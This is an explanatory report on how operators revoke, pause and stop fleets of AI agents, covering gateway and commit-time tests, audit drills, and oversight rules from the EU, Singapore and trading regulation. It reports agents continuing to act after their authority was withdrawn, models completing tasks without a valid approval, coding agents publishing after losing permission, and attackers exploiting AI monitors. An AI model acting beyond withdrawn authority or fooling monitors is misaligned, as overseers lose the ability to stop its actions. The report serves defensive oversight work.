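| C3 | The receiver has checked and saved the notice | The notice is on disk at D's company |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and sent a receipt | D's gateway refuses payments under the grant |
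| C5 | No effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period | Payment records show no such payment in the next hour |

For a delegation edge e and an observation period W, they define completion as

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

The formula omits C1 to C3 because they show only that the notice is making progress. Even C5 does not establish full closure. It covers a fixed list of gateways and calls over a limited time, so it shows that nothing happened but does not rule out something happening later.

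### Why an acknowledgement cannot settle the outcome

Many systems report success at C2 or C3, and an operator might hope to infer the rest from good delivery records. Liu and colleagues prove that this is impossible by comparing two cases:

1. The receiver saves the notice and passes it to every gateway. All the gateways refuse later calls.
2. The receiver saves the same notice, but its link to one gateway has failed. That gateway still accepts the old authority, and one payment goes through.

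The evidence from C0 to C3 is identical in both cases, so a program given only this evidence must return the same answer for both. If it returns "complete", it is wrong in the second case. If it returns anything else, it fails to identify the first case as complete.

To confirm that a revocation is complete, the operator needs evidence from the gateways and the points of effect, or a guarantee that holds even if no notice arrives, such as a credential's expiry. Better analysis of the delivery records cannot substitute for either.

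### The test with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues then created the second case on 16 rented servers, eight of which were gateways. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The fault was a firewall rule that blocked only receiver 2's connections to its gateways. Receiver 2 still acknowledged and saved every notice.

After each revocation, Liu and colleagues sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would create a file or add a database row if a gateway allowed it. They counted the files and rows directly, so the result did not depend on what the gateways reported.

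| Condition | Calls allowed | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Both receivers reach their gateways | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Receiver 2 cannot reach its gateways | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| The link is working again | 0 of 225 | 0 |

All three conditions were run 30 times, then another 30 times on 16 new servers. Every round gave the same numbers.

The share of calls that took effect, 49.78%, was predictable before the test began because the test assigned calls to gateways in rotation. One gateway received 29 calls and the other seven received 28 each. Receiver 2's four gateways received 4 × 28 = 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. If the fault had cut off just one gateway with 28 calls, the share would have been 12.44%.

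The test shows what happens once a receiver loses its gateways, but not how often that occurs. The figure is therefore not a failure rate for revocations in the field, even with 60 identical rounds. The test's main result is that the sender's records looked the same with and without the fault, although the fault let 112 unauthorised effects through.

The result also held with another kind of gateway. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a single computer with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking permissions, 112 of 225 calls again took effect.

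### A working agent with stale authority

In the gateway test, the calls followed a fixed list. A real agent reacts to refusals, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own next step. They took it unmodified from MCPMark, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, and ran it on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent attempted ten tasks twice in each condition. The researchers withdrew its authority after its first tool call had finished but before it saw the result. The agent could then retry, switch tools, make a new plan or stop.

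| | Full enforcement | Partial enforcement (notice saved, gateway not updated) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent usually gave up soon after a refusal and carried on when its calls succeeded. That explains much of the difference between 31 calls and 344, so the two totals shouldn't be compared as a ratio. But they show that a missed gateway can have serious consequences, because an agent with stale authority keeps finding more work to do. Of the 145 effects, 66 were changes to files and 79 to a database.

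The test covered one model on ten tasks. The agent completed only 4 of 60 assignments, including the runs with no revocation, so the test is better evidence of what an agent attempts than of what useful work it does. In two runs with partial enforcement, the agent made further calls that changed nothing.

### Collecting evidence from gateways

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that combines receipts from gateways with separate records of effects. The operator sets the list of gateways, the expected calls and the observation period in advance. The monitor reports that a revocation is complete only if every gateway has sent a receipt, the period has ended, and no call got through. If a payment goes through, the monitor keeps the violation on record even if a missing receipt arrives later.

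The monitor's developers compared it with two simpler rules on eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that relied on C3 classified all eight as complete and was wrong seven times. A rule that relied on C4 was wrong five times, because a receipt cannot show whether a payment went through despite the revocation. The monitor classified all eight correctly, but its developers chose the cases and made the comparison after the main test.

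Saving this evidence takes time in a large fleet. Saving receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, and saving the outcomes of 10,000 calls took 10.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact work could pause until the receipts arrive, which would suit D's payments.

A missing receipt should also trigger another attempt to deliver the notice. The original sender may not retry, because it has already marked the notice as delivered. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues combined direct notices with repairs from other gateways and a log that any gateway could read. When 20% of the direct routes failed, each gateway accepted an average of 0.9 stale calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways only checked a log every ten seconds. Repair used eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the routes down, gateways still accepted far fewer stale calls, but repair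 exceeded the message limit Liu and colleagues had set beforehand.

The monitor also depends on complete mediation, so it can report completion while payments continue through a connection that nobody listed.

### Requests already past the gateway

Even when every gateway has applied a revocation, a request that one of them approved earlier may still be on its way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, showed this in Kafka, widely used software that stores and passes on messages through servers called brokers. He paused a request to write data just after a broker had authorised it. He then deleted the permission and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. When he let the request continue, Kafka still stored the data.

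His own first model of Kafka treated the revocation as complete once all the brokers had applied it. The model was accurate, but it ended at the permission check, and the write happened later. He argues that proof of completion must reach what he calls the "effect frontier", the last moment at which anything can prevent an effect. For D, this might be when the bank irrevocably accepts a payment order.

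An empty queue can mislead an operator in the same way. NATS, another messaging system, can show no stored or pending messages while a program is still working on one it has already received, and that program can then publish a result. If C's queue is empty, the deposit may have moved on to D.

Santos-Grueiro considers authority ended when nobody can obtain a new authorisation under the grant and no earlier authorisation can still lead to an effect the application would reject. Harmless work that began before the revocation, such as a price lookup, can still finish.

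For Kafka, he built a barrier called Effect Fence. It blocks new use of the withdrawn permission and delays the reply to the operator until earlier writes have finished. In a test installation, this closed the gap for one common kind of write without delaying unrelated requests. The earlier writes still happen, so the operator knows when they have ended but still has to deal with the data they stored.

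Santos-Grueiro examined six paths in Kafka, NATS, Kubernetes and GitHub. He chose them because they work differently, so they show several ways a completion report can be wrong, but not how common each error is.

### Retiring one manager's authority

A fleet's actions take effect in many places, and some of its work has more than one source of authority. Zhu and Wang propose a standard called root-scoped quiescence. It is met when no listed system can accept another effect under a root's retired authority and the operator can account for everything those systems accepted earlier. Work under other roots can continue.

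Suppose C has queued the $4,000 deposit under the operations manager's grant. The finance manager's grant also covers payments to suppliers, and it still stands. The operations manager decides at noon to retire her grant, and the protocol proceeds as follows:

1. **Retire the root's grant.** The manufacturer's ledger marks the current generation of her grant as retired. In the same indivisible step, it fixes the list of systems that could act under the grant and the list of handoffs already on their way. Zhu and Wang call this step the cut.
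2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer now refuses to create, pass on or enlarge any authority under that generation. C cannot obtain a new permission for the deposit, but it can still use one it already has.
3. **Fence each point of effect.** D's gateway learns of the cut and installs a fence at 12:02. It refuses a deposit that arrives under the retired grant at 12:03. If it accepted the deposit at 12:01, that acceptance stands, and the gateway must issue a receipt that identifies the payment and the authority behind it.
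4. **Account for work in transit.** Every handoff has its own number. Each one on the list must end in exactly one way: the receiving system accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
5. **Move shared work to another valid root.** If the deposit is still in C's queue, the finance manager's grant may be able to support it. Otherwise C must drop it.

The third step needs receipts because of the period between the cut and the fence. Notice of the cut takes time to reach D's company, and the two companies' clocks may disagree. The gateway therefore uses the order of events in its own log to decide whether a payment came before or after the fence, so nobody has to compare the gateway's clock with the manufacturer's.

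The fourth step prevents an error that can occur even when every system reports accurately. C checks its queue just after sending the deposit request and finds it empty. D checks just before the request arrives and also finds nothing. Both checks miss the request because it is in transit. Comparing the number of messages sent and received is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal. If D accepts the request, the deposit becomes D's unfinished work and still has to end.

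C needs the new authorization decision described earlier to complete the fifth step; changing the label on the deposit is not enough. The finance manager's grant must replace the old authority in a single operation.

This step needs care when the reason for the revocation is suspected fraud. An automatic check might find that the finance manager's grant allows supplier payments and approve the forged deposit. The protocol would have worked correctly, since the payment no longer depends on the retired grant, but the money would still go to the thief. The manufacturer should have the finance manager confirm the bank details before any suspect payment moves to her authority.

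### Complete, not complete or cannot tell

A verifier combines signed reports from all the listed systems and reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Zhu and Wang's term | When it applies to the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the records show how every handoff and payment ended |
| Not complete | Not quiescent | There is a known problem, such as the deposit still waiting in C's queue under the old grant |
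| Cannot tell | Indeterminate | There is no known problem, but a report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If D's company does not answer and the deposit is still in C's queue, the verdict is "not complete", and the manufacturer knows what to fix. Waiting never turns either negative verdict into "complete".

The answer can remain "cannot tell" forever if D's company offers no fence and no way to list its pending work. A delayed payment might be waiting there, and the manufacturer would see the same thing whether or not it was. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can resolve this from the remaining evidence, for much the same reason that delivery records cannot settle the gateway test. The practical remedy is for the manufacturer to require a fence and a list of pending work in its contract with D's company, before it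 needs them.

### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested the rules with a ledger and a worker program on one computer. The central comparison, mentioned earlier, checked whether a late effect could get through after a cancellation. In each run, the worker scheduled the effect, the controller intervened, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the effect, so the timing was the same whichever controls the run used.

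| Controls used | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same controls, with a restart of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same controls, with a second program that had opened the ledger before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

Only runs with both a cut and a fence rejected the effect. The other ten cases tested the accounting. Two ended in "cannot tell" because information was missing, and two ended in "not complete" because work was unfinished or a message was in transit. One case moved work to a second root, and another produced receipts for two effects that the system had accepted before the fence. The remaining four covered repeated requests for a certificate and attempts to break the rules, such as using one approval when the work needed two.

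All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separate checking program agreed with the results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but little evidence of how it would work in a real fleet, because no bank, cloud service or outside agent took part and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local file.

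The accompanying proofs cover far more situations than the 17 cases, but they depend on conditions a company may struggle to meet. The list of systems must be complete, every effect must pass through a fence, and each provider must report its pending work correctly. No revocation, even one judged "complete", undoes a payment the gateway has already accepted.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

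A system can also check authority every time an action takes effect, whether or not anyone has announced a revocation. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization. Just as the deposit becomes final, the system would confirm that:

- the manager's approval still stands;
- the facts behind it, such as the supplier's bank account, have not changed;
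- any earlier steps it depends on have finished;
- the account and amount match the ones she approved;
- nobody has cancelled this run or route.

All of these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the deposit while the supplier's record is at version 7, with the correct account. Someone changes the account, creating version 8. She approves the deposit again, then notices the change and withdraws the second approval. A gateway that checks each condition separately might find that the first approval is still live and the second matches the current record. It would then pay the new account, even though neither approval permits this.

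The system must also check the approval and carry out the action as one indivisible step. In one test, one service updated tickets at an agent's request, and a separate service stored the approvals. Rechecking the approval shortly before the update caught earlier withdrawals. But when the withdrawal came between the recheck and the update, the update went through in all 15 runs.

Some tools provide no way to close this gap. GitHub's own interface lets a program merge code only if it is exactly the version a person reviewed. The agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested in *When Does Authorization End?* lacked this option, and in a controlled run it merged a different version. Checking more often would not help, because the code can change after the last check.

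Failures of this kind have occurred in products on the market. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concerned OpenClaw, so the collection cannot show how common the problem is across the industry.

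### Whether agents notice a lost approval

An agent that learned of a revocation might stop by itself. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 service tasks and told them to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table counts the runs, on a system with no commit-time check, in which a model still completed the task without authority.

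| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. The column without a signal reflects a harder test than it appears, since the model could not have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 runs.

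Notices worked well for three of the models. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol usually did, in 34 of 36 runs after the change. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had already sent its request. A notice can always arrive too late, so it cannot replace enforcement at the gateway.

Refusing an action at the moment of commitment need not waste the agent's work. In another test, coding agents fixed a bug and then lost permission to publish to the live system. Without a check on that permission, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models still published all 12 of their changes. With the check, no changes reached the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test system it still had permission to use.

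The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Its protection depends on every action going through it and on a correct list of the facts that each approval relies on. If the list omits the supplier's bank account, a payment can still go through after that account has changed.

### When approval and payment are in different systems

If one system stores the approvals and makes the payments, it can check the approval as it pays, and revoking an approval takes effect on the next payment attempt. But the manufacturer keeps its managers' approvals, and D's company makes the payments, so the two systems cannot easily check the approval and pay in one indivisible step.

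Santos-Grueiro closes the gap with a reservation. The manufacturer's approval service would issue a short-lived permission for one exact payment, and D's gateway would use up that permission as it made the payment. Nobody could use the permission twice or change the amount.

If the manager withdraws her approval just after the service issues a ten-second reservation, D can still pay until the reservation expires. Because the clocks may differ, D could pay up to 12 seconds after the reservation began, even if each clock is within one second of the correct time. The manufacturer should therefore not call the revocation closed until every outstanding reservation has been used or has expired.

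Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before an honest payment finishes. In tests on cloud servers with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, about 96% of requests finished with a limit of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished with a limit of 300. Real payments between companies may take longer, because the test servers were in the same data centre zone.

Shared records caused more trouble than short limits. When 16 requests to change the same record were made at once, only one succeeded, because it created a new version and the other 15 approvals applied to the old one. The records agent, C, could run into this problem whenever A and B work with the same supplier. The manufacturer can avoid many needless refusals by tying each approval only to the facts it depends on, such as the bank account, so that a new phone number in the supplier's record does not block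 a payment.

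## What would show that people oversee a fleet?

A manufacturer that has installed gateways, fences and short-lived reservations still has to show that its managers can use them. If an insurer or a regulator asks whether people oversee the fleet, the answer involves three separate claims:

- **Permission:** a named person may intervene and has a control for doing so.
- **Timing:** that person can learn of a problem and act before the harm happens.
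- **Effect:** the intervention stops the work it should stop and leaves other work running.

A policy document supports only the claim about permission. It might state that the operations manager can halt any payment, but it cannot show that anyone would reach her at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A stop button shows little more than that a developer provided a control. Some of the frameworks Khan tested reported a cancellation and then let the cancelled action take effect. Even pressing the button within ten seconds has no effect if D's gateway never receives the order.

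### What agent products document

Most of the public evidence concerns permission. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously had none documented: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so the manufacturer could not stop A there without also stopping B.

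Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, two agents that operate a web browser, gave users no way to step in once a task had started. Six business platforms could start an agent when an email arrived or a database changed, with nobody involved while it worked. Twelve of the 30 products offered customers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit, so they might not learn of a problem until the agent had finished.

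These counts are based on documentation, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so the counts don't show how well a product stops, whether or not it has a documented stop control. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. There is even less evidence on how well the controls work. The index lists documented outside testing for only three products, and a safety test doesn't necessarily cover stop controls.

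Vendor surveys are weaker evidence. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% expected to gauge the effects within minutes. The difference is plausible, since finding an agent is easier than tracing everything it did. But the respondents were rating themselves, WanAware benefits if they feel unprepared, and IT Brew does not give the sample size.

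### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text as of July 27, 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build in oversight measures where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

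- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article does not require the same button on every product. It also sets no deadline for a halt, defines no safe state and prescribes no test. The word "effectively" implies more than permission, but a regulator would have to look elsewhere for a way to measure it.

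Article 14's larger gap for a fleet is that it does not mention credentials, sub-agents or delegated authority. A provider could give records agent C a stop button that halts it safely while payment agent D keeps using the authority C gave it. Lawyers could argue over whether C and D form one system. The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

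Article 14 puts the design duty on providers, and a separate section of the Act sets out deployers' obligations. The manufacturer would probably fall outside both, because Annex III does not list ordering spare parts or paying invoices. If the manufacturer used the same agents to choose between job applicants, the rules would apply.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on July 27, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include Article 14 and the deployers' obligations.

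The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

Some vendors overstate these duties. The AI Act's requirement that companies be able to halt high-risk systems safely has never been in force, and it will be subject to a proportionality test when it is. Yet JetStream claims in its kill switch announcement, published by Help Net Security, that the requirement already applies. It also cites the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, as if they were comparable, but both are voluntary unless a contract obliges a company to follow them. JetStream also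 promises proof that a person can halt an AI system on demand. Its log may record who ordered a stop and why, but proving that the stop worked also requires records from the systems where the agent acted.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore has published more detailed advice on agents than the EU has put into Article 14, but companies are free to ignore it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from January, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Several of its recommendations concern stopping agents or limiting their access:

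- Prepare procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline and limiting its impact.
- Give each agent a unique identity linked to an accountable party, and manage all identities centrally so that staff can remove the ones they no longer need.
- Limit each grant to a period or session, and give no agent more authority than the person who authorised it.
- Refuse an action by default if no supervisor is reachable, or if no approval policy covers it.

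The framework also recommends that authority generally not be transferable. Followed strictly, this would stop C from passing its payment authority to D, so the manufacturer would have to give D its own grant. Bucci and colleagues take the opposite view because they expect a ban on delegation to lead to shared credentials. The framework acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that act for several people or start sub-agents, and the manufacturer would meet this difficulty at once because C acts for two managers.

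IMDA also recommends auditing the people who approve actions. An organisation can track how often reviewers reject or change a request, how quickly they answer, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve requests without reading them.

But a rejection rate alone is hard to interpret. If one request in 100 is bad and a manager receives 100 a day, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that a given day has no bad requests. A manager who judged every request correctly would reject nothing on more than a third of days, and on those days would look the same as one who approved everything without reading it. Planting bad requests and checking whether the manager rejects them would distinguish the two.

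The framework includes examples from companies. Dayos, which automates IT support, lets its agent resolve the 60% of requests that the company considers low-risk and reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Engineers must approve the agent's fixes for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The drug company MSD is building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, and plans to finish it before allowing higher levels of autonomy. These examples show that companies can sort work by risk, but they are self-reported, and the framework gives no results from attempts to stop an agent.

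In the United States, the kill switch bills would create duties for the largest model suppliers, but neither had passed by mid-September. NIST, the federal standards agency, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a concept paper open for comment from February 5 to April 2, sets out considerations for a potential project on applying identity standards to agents. The project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarizes the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. This work may eventually help companies identify agents and control their access, but it imposes no duty to stop an agent or revoke a credential.

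### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Investment firms in the EU have had a stricter duty since 2018. Many use algorithms that send orders to buy and sell without a person approving each one, and a faulty algorithm can lose a great deal of money in minutes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

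The firm must also be able to identify, for every order it has sent, the algorithm responsible and the trader, desk or client behind it. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures rather than rely on a single button or piece of software, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

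Many of the firm's other duties have close equivalents in the example fleet:

| Duty of a trading firm | Equivalent for the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders or any subset | Cancel all pending payments, or only those from A |
| Identify the algorithm and the person or client behind each order | Trace each payment through D and C to A or B, and to a manager |
| Give compliance staff access to the kill function, or constant contact with someone who has it | Make sure someone outside operations and finance can order a stop |
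| Generate alerts within five seconds of an event | Alert the manager within seconds of a suspicious request |
| Test emergency contacts periodically, including out of hours | Phone the managers at night and time their response |
| Disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it | Suspend an agent that keeps repeating a payment |
| Compare the firm's own logs with those of venues and brokers | Compare the fleet's logs with the bank's records |

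The regulation also requires the firm to test a new algorithm away from live trading before using it, and to check that staff can switch it off where necessary. Every year, the firm must test its systems and controls, including the kill function, with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also test its continuity plans, which cover when to use the kill function and what to do with outstanding orders. The risk management staff write an annual validation report, the internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it.

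The regulation allows something close to delegation, in which a firm lets clients send orders to a venue under the firm's own trading code. The firm must pass every order through controls that only it can change, and must be able to stop any client's orders. If a client extends this access to its own clients, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart, though it need not know who they are. D's company could likewise have each request carry a code for the operations line or the finance line, and could then block one line without learning how the manufacturer organises its managers.

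The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as the UK's financial regulator reproduces it, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member is technically unable to do so. The manufacturer could also ask for this service in its contract with D's company, so that an outage at the manufacturer would not leave forged deposits in D's queue.

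### Where the comparison fails

An unexecuted trading order waits at a known venue that has a standard way to cancel it, but many of an agent's actions take effect immediately. Once C has emailed a supplier, no one can cancel the email, and a bank may treat a payment as final as soon as it accepts the payment order. The kill function does not reverse completed trades either, so in both settings the operator can only stop what has not yet happened.

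Cancelling orders also doesn't stop the algorithm from sending new ones, so the regulation adds separate controls to block or disable the algorithm. A manufacturer that copied only the kill function would empty D's queue while A kept filling it.

A trading firm knows which venues it connects to and which kinds of message it can send, but an agent with general tools may find a route that nobody listed, or leave a request in a file for another agent to read. Doubling the number of messages is a sensible stress test for a system that sends the same few kinds of order all day. A fleet of agents is more likely to fail because of one unusual email, so its tests need a wide range of inputs more than a large number of them.

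Investment firms also face closer supervision. They need a licence, and financial authorities can demand their records, whereas no comparable authority checks whether a parts manufacturer can stop its agents. The trading rules show that lawmakers can define a stop precisely and require firms to test it, but not how often the kill function has worked in an emergency.

### A test for the example fleet

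An auditor could test all three controls on the live fleet with payments too small to matter. A copy of the fleet is useful for rehearsal, but it may lack the forgotten connection that causes trouble in the real one. The auditor would first open a bank account in the name of a test supplier, and both managers would authorise $1 payments to it. The test would then run as follows:

1. The auditor and the managers write down which agents should lose which authority, and which should keep it.
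2. The auditor starts one payment request a second along each line, through A, C and D for operations and through B, C and D for finance.
3. A manager orders a pause, a restriction or a withdrawal, and the auditor notes the time of the order.
4. The auditor counts the payments that the bank accepts, without relying on the fleet's own dashboard.

The auditor should count C and D twice, once for each manager, because either could correctly lose authority for one manager's work and keep it for the other's. Adding one entry each for A and B gives six, three for each manager.

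| | Pause the operations chain | Narrow C to read-only for A's work | Withdraw the operations manager's root grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | From the order to the last operations payment or email | From the order to the last payment or record change by C or D for A | From the order to the last effect under her grant |
| Late effects | Operations payments and emails that leave during the pause | Payments and record changes for A after the order | Effects under her grant after the order |
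| Agents wrongly stopped | B, C or D, if finance work stops | C or D, if it cannot read for A or pay for B | B, C or D, if it loses authority for finance |
| Agents missed | A, C or D, if it acts for operations during the pause | C or D, if it can still pay for A | A, C or D, if any gateway still accepts its authority |
| Record to keep | Times of the pause, decision and restart, with the bank and email logs | C's scope before and after, the line each request took, every refusal and who restored the scope | The grant's number, a receipt from each gateway and the outcome of every pending item |

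**Pausing.** The auditor asks A to pay a deposit and send a confirmation email at the same time, because the pause did not stop parallel actions in Khan's tests. During the pause, the manager rejects one payment and approves another. After the restart, the bank should never receive the rejected payment and should receive the approved one exactly once.

**Narrowing.** The auditor sends four kinds of request: read for A, pay for A, read for B and pay for B. Only "pay for A" should fail. The other three are essential because a broken payment system would also refuse A's payments, which might look like a successful restriction. The auditor then labels one of A's deposits as work for B, and the gateway should still refuse it.

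**Withdrawing.** Before the withdrawal order, the auditor leaves one deposit in C's queue, schedules another for the next hour and gives D a third to hold. All three must have recorded outcomes before the manufacturer calls the withdrawal complete. Payments that D's gateway accepted before the order should be counted separately. If D's company will not supply its records, the auditor should report "cannot tell" rather than a pass.

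The records should include refused requests as well as completed ones. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, a director issues a credential with a spending ceiling before each monthly run of the payroll agent. A tamper-proof log records every step, including any action the system blocked. An auditor could compare such a log with the bank's records and investigate every payment that appears in only one of them.

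The four measures should stay separate. If the last forbidden payment reaches the bank 90 seconds after the withdrawal, about 90 payments are late. Shutting down the whole fleet might reduce that to five, but it would also stop all three finance entries. A single combined score could make the shutdown look better even on a day when finance had urgent invoices to pay.

### How fast is fast enough

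"In time" has a definite meaning only after the manufacturer decides how much it can afford to lose:

time allowed = tolerable loss ÷ (size of each payment × payments per minute)

If D can make one $5,000 payment a minute and the manufacturer can tolerate a $20,000 loss, the manufacturer has four minutes from the first bad request to the last late payment. If the alert takes 30 seconds and the manager needs two minutes to answer her phone and decide, the remaining steps can take at most 90 seconds. If she takes ten minutes to answer at night, the manufacturer will exceed its loss limit even if the gateway works perfectly.

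A test that begins with the manager's order therefore measures only the last part. In some tests, the auditor should plant a suspicious invoice and start timing when A first requests the payment. This also shows whether the manager notices an alert while working through a queue of approvals.

One successful test is weak evidence that a control works. Suppose the control lets a late payment through in a fraction p of emergencies. The chance of n successful tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. After 20 successes, a failure rate of up to about 14% is still consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies and do not all repeat the same conditions, so 59 automated runs on a quiet afternoon would provide almost no evidence of how the control would perform on a Sunday night.

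### When drills become theatre

Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it by emptying the queues, choosing a healthy agent and putting the best engineer on duty. They can then pass every quarter while their ability to handle a real emergency declines. The same objection applies to the trading rules, because they rely heavily on firms assessing themselves once a year.

Unannounced tests make this kind of preparation harder. The auditor can pick the time at random, include nights and holidays, and tell none of the managers on duty. The simplest test is a phone call at 3 a.m. to check that someone with the authority to stop an agent answers. If a test sends payments, a senior person must know about it and be able to end it. The bank and D's company must also agree to it in advance, or they may treat the payments as fraud and freeze real accounts. They could agree to a three-month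 period instead of a date, which would preserve most of the surprise.

If surprise tests are frequent, staff may assume that every alarm is a test and respond slowly to a real one. A few varied tests a year would be better than weekly ones, with a rule that everyone treats an alarm as real until the auditor ends the test.

Outside evaluators can also choose scenarios that the company would avoid. Scale AI employs people who pose as ordinary users, hackers or misaligned agents to make a client's agents misbehave. In a recent project for a professional services firm, its testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a task with several exchanges, according to IT Brew. Scale sells these tests, and the figure comes from one client. The figure also doesn't show what happens after someone tries to stop the agents, which an oversight test has to measure.

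An evaluator has a reason to be lenient toward the company that pays it. The manufacturer can limit this by letting the evaluator choose the scenarios, keep the list of expected results, and collect records directly from the bank and D's company. Direct records also reduce reliance on AI monitors. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which provides safety evaluations, told IT Brew that attackers can exploit how a monitor interprets logs. A count of payments at the bank does not depend on that interpretation.

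Evaluators can test the drill by planting a fault. With the manufacturer's agreement, they could block revocation notices to one gateway before a manager withdraws her grant. The drill's results should show a missed agent and a number of late payments. If they show success instead, the manufacturer should also distrust its earlier passes.
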